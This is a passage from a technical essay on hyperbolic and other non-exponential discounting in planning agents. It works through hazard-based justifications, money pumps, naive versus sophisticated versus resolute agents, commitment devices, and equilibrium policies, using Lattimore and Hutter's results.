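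Pitis proved that for any constant γ below 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal and gives it the same value as under the agent's variable discounting. An observer who saw only the agent's optimal behaviour therefore could not detect that its discounting varied. A constant factor may still rank suboptimal plans in the wrong order, which matters for an agent that never finds the optimal one.

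### A hazard of unknown size

An agent may also discount because it or the promised reward might not survive the delay. The hazard rate is the chance of such a loss per unit of time. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the chance of surviving a delay t is e^(−λt). An agent that weights each reward by its chance of survival therefore discounts exponentially, with γ = e^(−λ).

In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the hazard is constant but unknown. Fedus and colleagues, who later built deep learning agents on his result, retrace the argument. Suppose that the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The chance of surviving to t is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

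∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function. It flattens out because survival over a long delay is likely only if the hazard is low, so low-hazard cases make up more of the average as the delay grows.

Different beliefs about the hazard produce different discount curves. *Why wait?* (2026) uses the gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter n and includes Sozou's case at n = 1. As n grows, the agent becomes more certain of the hazard, and in the limit its discounting is exponential. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that an agent earning a steady reward for as long as it survives has a finite value only if n is above 1. Sozou's case does not meet this condition because its expected survival time is infinite.

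So far the agent has only looked ahead from the start. Once it has survived for a time τ, it has evidence that the hazard is low. Bayes' rule multiplies the original density by the chance of surviving that long, e^(−λτ), which makes the new density proportional to

e^(−λ(1/k + τ)).

This is again an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/(1/k + τ) = k/(1 + kτ). Putting this mean in place of k gives the new weight at delay t:

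1/(1 + kt/(1 + kτ)) = (1 + kτ)/(1 + k(τ + t)).

The right-hand side is the agent's original weight on the date τ + t, multiplied by 1 + kτ. Every remaining date gets the same multiplier, so the updated weights pass the test in Theorem 13 and the agent does not change its plans. The updated weights are those of the anchored hyperbola, with τ in place of m.

The same holds for any beliefs about the hazard. Let S(t) be the chance, judged at the start, of surviving to date t. Given survival to time τ, the chance of lasting until a later date u is S(u)/S(τ), so updating divides all the remaining weights by the same number. Surviving gives the agent new information but does not change its plan, because the plan for Tuesday only ever applied if the agent and the offer were still there on Tuesday.

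Schultheis and colleagues use exactly these weights in their reinforcement-learning agents. They present hyperbolic discounting as a way to model preference reversals, but their agents do not abandon plans.

### Sixteen or thirty, with updating

Suppose the agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday discounts because of an unknown hazard, with k = 1. If it and the offer survive Monday, it should lower k to 1/2.

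| Day and belief | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Value of 16 | Value of 30 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, k = 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Tuesday, k updated to 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| Tuesday, k reset to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 15 | 16 |

The updating agent waits for the 30. Both values have doubled since Monday, because the chance of surviving to Tuesday was 1/2. The reversal returns only if the agent resets k to 1, as if Tuesday's hazard were a new draw, independent of its survival on Monday.

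The reset would not be justified even if the agent believed that the world draws a new hazard every day. An agent that believed this on Monday would give itself an independent 1/2 chance of surviving each day, so its weights would be 1, 1/2 and 1/4. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1/2, and the agent would plan from the start to take the 16. The agent that reverses assumes on Monday that a single hazard governs the whole week, then on Tuesday ignores what it learned about that hazard on Monday.

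### What economists have made of the hazard argument

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, split observed discounting into the probability of survival and pure time preference, which is how a person would discount if survival were certain. He proved that a person who updates by Bayes' rule keeps to her plans if and only if her pure time preference is exponential, however the hazard rate changes over time. If that preference is exponential, her observed impatience declines with delay exactly when the hazard rate falls over time.

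In Halevy's simplest example, some promises are always kept and others never are. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a promise will never be kept, and otherwise does not discount. She takes 100 now over 110 next week, because the promised 110 is worth only 88 to her. If both payments are a year further off, the same doubt applies to each, and she prefers the 110, now worth 88 to her, to the 100, now worth 80. When the year is up and she can take the 100, she knows that the promise is good, so she still waits for the 110. He cites a 1956 experiment in which children chose delayed rewards more often once they had more trust in the person making the promise.

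The risk of death fits this account less well, because for adults it rises with age. Halevy replies that people do not know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence that she is robust, so the risk she believes she faces can fall even while her true risk rises. If her beliefs about her frailty follow an exponential distribution, her perceived risk falls only if her initial estimate of the yearly risk exceeds the rate at which the true risk grows. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, or grow about 9% a year, so she would have to start out believing that her risk of dying was more than 9% a year. Doubt that promises will be kept is a more plausible source of the pattern.

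Updating keeps choices consistent only when the passing of time is evidence about whatever is uncertain. In 2001 Martin Weitzman averaged over discount rates in much the same way to argue for declining rates in public investment, but the rates he averaged reflected differences within the population. Surviving another year does not show which of those rates is right, so it gives no reason to update. Halevy cites Omar Azfar's observation that Weitzman's approach leads to inconsistent choices.

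In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin objected that Sozou's model cannot explain the broken plans that first made hyperbolic discounting interesting. Their main example, from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, is a tax return that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, people prefer the earlier date, but when April comes they put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the model "predicts just the opposite", because by late March the chore has not gone away, so the person should think the hazard lower, discount the later date less and be more determined not to postpone.

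They are right that the model produces no reversal, but it does not strengthen the original preference in any useful sense. The comparison in February already assumed that the tax return would still need doing on 1 April. In the 16-or-30 example, the gap between the two values grows from 2 to 4 overnight, but their ratio stays at 4 to 5. Any offer that would have changed the agent's mind on Tuesday would therefore have changed it on Monday.

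*Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) also doubts that uncertain payment is a general explanation of hyperbolic discounting, and favours the explanation that agents maximise the growth rate of their resources. If each payment takes a day to collect on top of the delay, the 16 and the 30 bring in 8 and 10 a day as seen from Monday, and 16 and 15 a day as seen from Tuesday, which are exactly the hyperbolic agent's values. Dasgupta and Maskin know this idea from foraging research, but find it unclear how to reconcile it with the usual assumption that agents maximise their total payoff.

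Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that rewards sometimes arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip either one at a rate of 0.1 a day. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 5, with a 25% chance, spread evenly over those days, of ripening sooner. The blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 10, with a 50% chance, also spread evenly, of ripening sooner. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the blackberries have the higher expected value at the start, 7.0 against 6.5. If nothing has ripened by the end of day 5, the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening early, and the raspberries now have the higher expected value, 10 against 9.3.

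The bird switches to the smaller, sooner reward, as a hyperbolic discounter would, but it is responding to new information and benefits from the switch. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned such switching into an urge. When the delivery dates are certain, as in many experiments, no new information arrives, so an animal or person who gives in to the urge is inconsistent.

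## What inconsistency costs an agent that does not foresee it

An agent can be naive without an explicit theory about itself if it replans at every step with its current discount weights and takes the first action of the best plan. This amounts to assuming that it will make every later choice with today's weights, which is false if its discounting is inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behaviour the mixed policy, because each action may come from a different plan. For a consistent agent, the mixed policy is worth exactly as much as the original plan.

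### An agent that never stops

In Lattimore and Hutter's main example, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent receives no reward while it waits and no further reward after it stops.

Suppose the agent counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. At step 1, it compares 1/2 for stopping now with 2/3 for stopping at step 2, so it plans to stop at step 2. At step 2, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It does the same at every later step, so it never stops and earns nothing, the worst possible result in this environment.

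The next table shows what two other agents make of the same choice.

| Stop at step | Reward | Exponential, γ = 0.9, at step 1 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1, at step 1 | Hyperbolic, at step 2 | Hyperbolic, at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.667 | – |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.608 | 0.625 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
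| 5 | 5/6 | 0.547 | 0.595 | 0.641 | 0.694 |

The exponential and hyperbolic agents both plan to stop at step 3 and do so, even though the hyperbolic agent is inconsistent because it reapplies its weights at every step. The hyperbolic agent would have stopped eventually in any case. No reward here exceeds 1, and it gives any delayed reward a weight of at most 0.909, so from step 10 onwards it never values waiting above stopping. The two-step agent gives the next step full weight, so no such limit makes it stop.

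Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs seldom have this problem, presumably because few strategic games keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting.

### Paying for plans that the agent will drop

Other environments do harm a hyperbolic agent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent with the weights 1/(1+t) that can go home or buy a gym membership, which gives a reward of −1. After buying the membership, the agent can still go home, or it can exercise, which gives a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later.

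At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home, having paid for a membership it never uses. An exponential agent wouldn't waste the fee. It buys and exercises if its γ is above about 0.59, and otherwise it doesn't buy.

Now suppose the membership never expires. On any given day, exercising that day is worth −1 to the hyperbolic agent, exercising the next day is worth 2, and exercising the day after that is worth about 2.2. The agent therefore always plans to exercise in two days and never does. Miller and Yampolskiy give a similar example, in which someone plays video games today and sincerely intends to clean his room tomorrow.

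*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this kind of procrastination in a simulation. An agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps in a row to reach a reward of 1,000. At each of 200 steps, one hyperbolic agent planned to take the 4 once more and then set out for the 1,000. It collected 792 in total, while an agent that always went for the large reward collected 33,000.

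With the other ten settings of the hyperbolic function, the agent either always took the small reward or always pursued the large one, and it always followed the plan it had made one step earlier. A larger k made the agents more patient, although the printed formula implies the opposite. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a planning program can fall into this loop, but not of how steeply it must discount to do so.

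### A limit on the loss

Lattimore and Hutter also proved a limit on how much replanning can cost. Call the agent at step 1 the first self. Its loss, which they call regret, is the value of its best plan minus the value of what the naive agent actually goes on to do, with both values calculated from the weights of step 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 15 gives

loss ≤ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_(T−1) + ε.

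Δₖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights used at step k and those used at step k+1, over every date from k+1 onwards. The tail term ε covers the distant future, which begins at T, the first step from which no policy can be expected to earn more than ε in total by the first self's weights. A smaller ε makes T later and so includes more differences.

The proof bounds the loss from each replanning separately. When the agent replans at step 2, its new plan is at least as good as the old one under the weights of step 2. The new plan can be worse under the weights of step 1, but only to the extent that the two sets of weights differ. Because no reward exceeds 1, this adds at most Δ₁ to the loss. Replanning at step 3 adds at most Δ₂, and so on until step T, after which the agent can lose at most ε more.

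Rescaling the weights an agent uses at one step doesn't change its choices, so we can rescale before comparing weights across steps. If the agent is consistent, rescaling can make the weights identical at every step, and the limit is then zero.

The agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday gives those days weights of 1/2 and 1/3 on Monday, and 1 and 1/2 on Tuesday. Halving Tuesday's weights gives 1/2 and 1/4, which differ from Monday's only for Wednesday, by 1/12. The largest reward here is 30 rather than 1, so the loss is at most 30/12 = 2.5. By Monday's weights, the agent actually loses 10 − 8 = 2 by taking the 16 instead of the 30.

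Theorem 17 shows that no general limit of this kind could be much lower. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the present step and full weight to every later step before a deadline. At each step it can turn off onto a side path with a reward of nearly 1 per step. Waiting one more step loses only the present reward, which the agent ignores, and the next side path has a very slightly higher reward. The agent therefore keeps waiting until the deadline has passed. With a deadline at step 12, the first self expects almost 10 and gets nothing, while the differences between successive weights add up to just over 10.

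The theorem suggests that rounding errors do little harm. Suppose an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 keeps its weights attached to dates, but rounding changes each weight by up to one part in ten million at every step. The differences then add up to less than 0.00002, while the whole future could be worth as much as 10. But small differences are harmless only if their sum is small, so an agent whose weights drift slightly at every step for a very long time could still lose a lot.

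Lattimore and Hutter also apply the theorem to an agent that can only search N steps ahead. Its underlying weights are consistent, but at each step one more date comes within range, and the weight on that date jumps from zero to its proper value. The agent's loss is at most roughly the total weight on the N dates just beyond the first search. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, that weight is about 0.05, compared with nearly 10 for the 50 steps within range. With N = 10, it is about 2.3, compared with 6.5. The two-step agent that never stops is an extreme case because it does not discount the future it cuts off. The limit on its loss is 2, which is also the most it could earn, so the theorem does not exclude any possible loss for this agent.

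### Trading the same claims back and forth

So far, nothing in the environment has tried to exploit the agent, but a trader could seek out an inconsistent agent and profit from its preference reversals. Philosophers call this a money pump, and economists often call it a Dutch book.

Suppose that on Monday the agent with weights 1/(1+t) owns a claim to 16 on Tuesday. A trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for an immediate fee of 1. The agent values the two claims at 8 and 10, so it accepts. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 0.5. The agent now values the 30 at 15 and the 16 at 16, so it accepts again. It has paid 1.5 and holds the claim it started with. The trader could have charged almost 2 on Monday and almost 1 on Tuesday, and can repeat the trades next week.

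An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 would also pay on Monday, but it would keep what it bought and refuse to trade back on Tuesday, because the 30 would then be worth 27 to it.

Several writers conclude from cases like this that any discounting other than exponential is irrational. Their argument needs all of the following premises:

- The agent applies the same non-exponential function of delay on both days.
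- On Monday, it does not foresee what it will do on Tuesday.
- Somebody offers it both trades.
- The two fees are losses to one agent.
- An agent that can lose in this way, with nothing to show for it, is irrational.

An artificial agent with a sliding discount function is designed to apply the same function at each decision, so it meets the premise that requires this. An agent with the anchored hyperbola does not, because it will have grown more patient by Tuesday. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it odd that the rationality of today's discounting should depend on what the agent does tomorrow.

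Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that growing more patient in this way is hard to justify, since it is unclear why the length of an agent's past should affect how much it cares about its future. An agent that discounts for an unknown hazard does have a reason to grow more patient, because its survival so far is evidence that the hazard is low.

### Whether the agent must be naive

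This pump works only on a naive agent, because one that foresaw Tuesday's exchange would refuse Monday's. Ahmed argues that foresight does not always help. In his example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2.

She starts with 60 units for Wednesday and 60 for Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. Each trade is an improvement by her weights at the time, but she ends up with only 50 units for each day.

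Suppose the second offer will come whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses the first trade, she will still accept the second and finish with 70 and 20. By Monday's weights, that is worth 86, while 50 and 50 is worth 90. She therefore does best to accept the first trade, even if she foresees what will happen.

### Whether anyone offers the trades

Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, objects that a trader can exploit a hyperbolic discounter only if the trader knows that the discounter will change her mind and at what prices she will trade. People rarely meet such traders, so the possibility of exploitation doesn't show that they actually lose money. The objection is weaker for a program whose discount function is public, or whose owner lets strangers make it offers until they work out the prices at which it will trade.

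Callender also notes that an inconsistent agent may never reverse a preference. He compares an exponential discounter whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with an inconsistent one whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. To exploit the inconsistent agent with a choice between a reward at delay 1 and a larger one at delay 2, a trader must set the earlier reward between 48% and 50% of the later one. At 49%, the trader can charge at most 0.5% of the larger reward for the first exchange and 1% for the second. A slight inconsistency thus gives the trader a small profit on a narrow range of offers, much as one would expect from Theorem 15.

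Competition between traders can protect even a naive agent. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) considers a naive consumer with quasi-hyperbolic weights (β = 1/2, δ = 1) who has goods to consume over three days. Her satisfaction on each day is the logarithm of what she consumes that day. She trades on day 1 and again on day 2.

| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
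|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader can leave an agent that does not foresee its own inconsistency with less on every day. When traders compete, they have to offer better prices, and the agent ends up with what it started with. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proved that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with (a money pump), whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that money pumps become plausible again if trading is costly, but only for agents that mispredict what they will do.

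An agent can avoid being pumped and still be harmed. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 for days 1, 2 and 3. She makes the first trade because she expects to consume 3, 1.5 and 1.5, but in a competitive market she again ends with 3, 2 and 1. Nobody has pumped her, since the total is unchanged and she has more on day 1. But by the weights she uses on any of the three days, she would have been better off keeping what she had.

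How much an agent loses from a contract by being naive about its own inconsistency depends heavily on the other party. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) finds that the loss to naive consumers with quasi-hyperbolic preferences vanishes as the contract grows longer, even if the consumers cannot commit themselves to it. The loss does not vanish if firms cannot require consumers to buy only from them, or if firms do not know how strongly consumers favour the present. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* finds a sudden drop in welfare between borrowers who predict their own behaviour correctly and those who do not, so a borrower who is only slightly wrong can lose a lot.

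### Whether the losses belong to one agent

Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description of a person as a succession of selves whose preferences may conflict. If Monday's self and Tuesday's self count as two agents, each paid a fee for something it wanted, and the trader profited from their disagreement. Traders often profit from disagreements between people, and this doesn't show that anyone is irrational.

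However, both selves would have preferred to make no trades, so the pump does more than favour one self over the other. By Monday's weights, the claim to 16 is worth 8 if the agent never trades, but only 8 − 1 − 0.25 = 6.75 if it makes all the trades. On Tuesday, with Monday's fee already gone, the agent has 15.5 when it could have had 16. Two people who each act sensibly can also harm each other in this way, but they usually have no means of acting as one, whereas an agent that makes plans on Monday for Tuesday is trying to act as one.

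Callender thinks people shouldn't be required to keep to their earlier preferences, because that asks too much of them. If someone said he had bought a bright orange car because he preferred that colour ten years ago, we would find him strange rather than rational. But a person's tastes and knowledge change over ten years. The 16-or-30 agent has the same discount function on Tuesday as on Monday and has learned nothing, so the example does little to excuse its inconsistency.

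### Whether inconsistency is irrational

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a time-inconsistent agent is not irrational, at least in the economist's sense. Economists require a rational agent's preferences to be complete (it can compare any two options), transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself). The agent must then choose the option it most prefers. The 16-or-30 agent meets all these conditions on both Monday and Tuesday. The conditions apply to each day's preferences separately, so Tuesday's ranking does not have to match Monday's.

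The obvious reply is that the agent's change of mind is predictable from its current preferences. Someone whose taste in cars changes could not have predicted the change from her earlier preferences. The hyperbolic agent can work out on Monday, using only its discount function and the date, that on Tuesday it will pay to undo the exchange it is about to pay for. It will make both payments every week unless it rewrites its discount function.

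Miller and Yampolskiy could answer that predicting a preference is not the same as having it. Monday's weights do not conflict with one another, and the agent will start again from 1 on Tuesday because of how it is built. This answer shows that each day's preferences are consistent, but the agent's actions over the two days still defeat aims that it has on both.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to conduct over time. A resolute agent would refuse Tuesday's exchange because it had decided on Monday to keep the 30, even though on Tuesday it preferred the 16. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody could exploit such an agent, but argues that rationality does not require resolve because it applies to each action on its own. The paper also questions whether being exploitable proves irrationality. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends such arguments against several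 standard objections, including the appeals to foresight and to resolve. However, it mainly targets agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory, and a hyperbolic discounter can satisfy those axioms every day.

Ahmed's conclusion is more cautious than the usual one. He says that exploitability gives "a reason" to call such preferences irrational, and that they are certainly inefficient. That seems about right for the discount function itself. The case against the naive agent is stronger because that agent also mispredicts its own behavior. Each Monday it pays for the claim to 30 because it expects to hold it until Wednesday, which it has never done.

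## Agents that foresee their own change of mind

Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices correctly, as a series of players in a game, one for each time step. Each player, or self, chooses only the action at its own step, to maximize total reward under that step's discount weights.

### Working backwards

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first self can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards. Otherwise it takes 1 and leaves the next choice to the second self, which can take 3 immediately or take 1 and then 3 a step later. The first self weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2 respectively. The second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

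| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers the outcome worth 9, but the second self would switch to the one worth 5. The first self can therefore get only 8 or 5, and it takes the 8. A naive agent would aim for the 9 and end up with the 5. Settling the last choice first and then working back one step at a time is called backward induction.

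The weights in this example are unusual, but foresight helps a hyperbolic agent in the same way. In the gym membership example, a sophisticated agent knows that it would go home without exercising, so it does not buy the membership. Foresight does not help an agent that cannot act on it. The agent that will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday has nothing to decide on Monday, so it knows in advance that it will take the 16 but cannot prevent it.

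A policy is an equilibrium policy if no self would gain, by its own weights, from changing its action while all the other selves follow the policy. This must hold after every history, including those the policy never leads to. In the example, "Move on, and then wait for the last 3" is not an equilibrium policy, because the second self would gain by taking its 3 immediately. If an agent is time consistent, all its selves rank outcomes the same way, and its best plan is an equilibrium policy.

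### Existence without a last step

Backward induction starts from the last step, which an agent that runs forever doesn't have. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 19 states that an equilibrium policy still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the remaining value approaches zero over time whatever the agent does.

The proof starts with shortened versions of the environment, in which all rewards after some step are zero. Backward induction gives an equilibrium policy for each version. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first ten steps, so infinitely many of these policies must agree on those steps. Infinitely many of that group must also agree on the first twenty steps. Repeating this argument for longer and longer stretches produces a single policy for the endless environment.

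Suppose some self could gain 0.01 by deviating from this policy. It would gain almost as much in a version of the problem that ends at a late enough step, because the missing rewards are worth almost nothing to it. But no self can gain by deviating in the shortened versions, so no self can gain in the endless one either.

### Two equilibria for one agent

Lattimore and Hutter apply this idea to the agent that counts only the present step and the next, in the environment where the reward for stopping keeps rising. The naive version never stops. A sophisticated self waits if it expects the next self to stop, because the next reward is larger. If it expects the next self to wait, it stops, because waiting would bring it nothing within its two-step horizon.

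Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate. If the agent doesn't randomise, it has exactly two equilibrium policies. The first stops at any odd step and collects 1/2 at step 1, and the second stops at any even step and collects 2/3 at step 2. Shortening the environment to end after an odd step gives the first policy, and shortening it to end after an even step gives the second.

The first self prefers the even-step policy, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest it can choose that policy because it moves first. But waiting at step 1 is only worthwhile if the self at step 2 also follows the even-step policy. Lattimore and Hutter leave open how the selves should settle on an equilibrium, and count this as another reason to give agents consistent discounting.

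Ties can also produce several equilibria. Suppose the reward on Tuesday is 15 instead of 16. The agent is then indifferent on Tuesday between taking the 15 and waiting for the 30, but on Monday it values them at 7.5 and 10. Both choices on Tuesday are equilibria, though Monday's self prefers waiting. *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2022) constructs equilibria for present-biased savers in which each self breaks such ties in favour of earlier selves.

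### Behaviour that no discount function reproduces

A sophisticated agent does not always behave like an ordinary agent with some other, consistent set of weights (Theorem 22).

Lattimore and Hutter's proof adds a first step that sends the agent left or right at random. On the left, it faces the choices in the first table, one step later. On the right, it faces the same choices, except that the tempting reward is 1 instead of 3. On the left, the agent takes the 4 because it expects its next self to give in to temptation. On the right, its next self would prefer to wait, so the agent moves on and collects 1, 1 and 3.

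An agent with one fixed list of weights could not make both choices, because it would have to value a single reward of 4 above the sequence 1, 1, 3 on the left and below it on the right. Both options are available on both sides. The only difference is a tempting reward that the agent never collects.

The theorem proves only that such cases exist. In the investment model of *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024), a sophisticated investor behaves like a naive one with a different value of β, so someone who saw only her choices could not tell whether she was sophisticated or naive.

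### Paying to bind a later self

A sophisticated agent may also be able to change the choices its later selves will face. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours his drink away in the morning because he knows how he will feel in the evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) distinguishes between removing an option, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, and making it less attractive. A retirement fund that charges a penalty for withdrawals makes early spending less attractive.

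An agent should give up reward for a commitment device if, by its present weights, the plan the device secures is better than what would otherwise happen by more than the reward given up. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, binding the second self is worth at most 9 − 8 = 1 to the first self. The comparison is with 8 rather than 5 because, without the device, a sophisticated agent would take the 4 and never reach the outcome worth 5.

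On Monday, the agent choosing between 16 and 30 would pay up to 10 − 8 = 2 to make sure it waits for the 30. On Sunday it would have paid about 2.17. In the last three and a half hours before the 16 is due, it would pay nothing, because by then it prefers the 16.

Some commitment devices cost less. On Tuesday the agent values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so any fine above 1 for taking the 16 would make it wait. If the agent can arrange the fine for free on Monday, it keeps to its plan and never pays the fine. A notice period also works, because an agent that had to announce its choice a day ahead would choose on Monday and ask for the 30.

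An exponential agent does not need commitment devices because its preferences stay consistent over time, and a naive agent does not realise that it needs them. If an agent gives up reward to remove one of its own options, and this does not affect anyone else's behaviour, it probably expects to change its mind.

Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, describes the standard view in decision theory that the present self can control later selves only by changing their incentives or options. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a method that needs no outside device. A person can treat each choice as a test case for similar future choices, which gives her a reason to keep a personal rule.

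Suppose the choice between 16 and 30 comes up every week. On any Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15. If the agent believes that next week's choice will match this week's, it must add next week's values, which are 2 for the 16 and 3.33 for the 30. The totals are 18 and 18.33, so it waits for the 30.

This rule can be an equilibrium if each self expects the next one to wait only if no earlier self has broken the rule. It fails if the agent knows which week will be the last. In that week the agent has no later choice to influence, so it takes the 16. The self a week earlier knows this will happen whatever it does, so it takes the 16 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week back to the first.

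### Sticking to a plan one no longer prefers

A resolute agent carries out its original plan without a commitment device, even when it now prefers something else. The next table compares the three kinds of agent by their initial weights.

| Agent | Lattimore and Hutter's example | 16 or 30, as seen from Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 8 | 8 |
| Resolute | 9 | 10 |

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that rational behaviour should depend only on the consequences an agent can still bring about. On this view, the agent should choose on Tuesday as if it had never faced an earlier choice, so Monday's plan gives it no reason to wait. For the agent to also do what it planned, its preferences must already be consistent.

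The philosopher Edward McClennen rejects the demand that agents ignore their earlier plans. Etchart (2002) similarly argues that, for preferences over risk, the usual arguments from dynamic consistency depend on unstated assumptions. Without those assumptions, someone who violates expected utility theory can still be dynamically consistent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, McClennen and David Gauthier think a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns, even if this sometimes requires an action that does not serve them. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. But if you expect to refuse, you can hardly form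 the intention. McClennen and Gauthier say that someone who did well to adopt the plan to drink should carry it out, which many philosophers find absurd.

Michael Bratman makes the more modest proposal that rational people are under some pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and that they should usually avoid changes they will regret once the plan is over. This regret test does not apply directly to the 16-or-30 agent, because the agent's discount function does not specify weights for past rewards. A designer would first have to decide how much weight the agent should give on Wednesday to rewards from Tuesday.

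The case for resolve is strongest when every self gains from it. Being able to drink the toxin makes a person richer both before and after the payment. In the money pump from the previous section, Monday's and Tuesday's selves would both be better off if the agent never traded. But when the 16-or-30 agent faces its choice only once, resolve requires Tuesday's self to give up something worth 16 for something worth 15, and it is reasonable to question why Monday's weights should count for more than Tuesday's.

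People do not often behave like sophisticated agents. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute.

A designer can make a program resolute by having it store its first plan and follow it. The program then behaves as if its first set of discount weights were attached to dates. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that existing reinforcement-learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting mainly compute such plans, which are best from the first self's point of view. Computing such a plan is a different problem from finding an equilibrium policy.

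### Computing equilibria for quasi-hyperbolic agents

Equilibria are easiest to describe for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because the agent discounts everything after the present step exponentially. Take any policy for the later selves, and let J be its ordinary exponential value with factor δ. The present self should then choose the action that maximises

reward now + βδ × expected J at the next state.

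If this gives back the policy we started with in every state, that policy is an equilibrium.

Balbus and colleagues list existence proofs, including one by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021). If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may randomise, an equilibrium policy that depends only on the current state always exists. Larger problems also need continuity conditions, for instance that a small change in the action changes the probabilities of the next states only slightly.

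A two-state problem shows why randomising may be necessary. In the rich state, the agent collects a reward of 17 and then moves to the poor state. In the poor state, it can either return to the rich state with certainty for no immediate reward, or take a reward of 2 and have only a 50% chance of returning. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

| What later selves do in the poor state | Value of returning directly | Value of dawdling |
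|---|---|---|
| Always return directly | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Always dawdle | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| Choose each with probability 1/2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The present self prefers to dawdle if later selves will return directly, and to return directly if they will dawdle. The only equilibrium policy that depends on the state alone is therefore to choose between the two at random. If the policy can also depend on the step number, the agent doesn't need to randomise, because alternating between returning and dawdling is also an equilibrium. Starting in the poor state, alternating is worth 18.9 or 18.6, depending on which action comes first, and both values are higher than the value of randomising.

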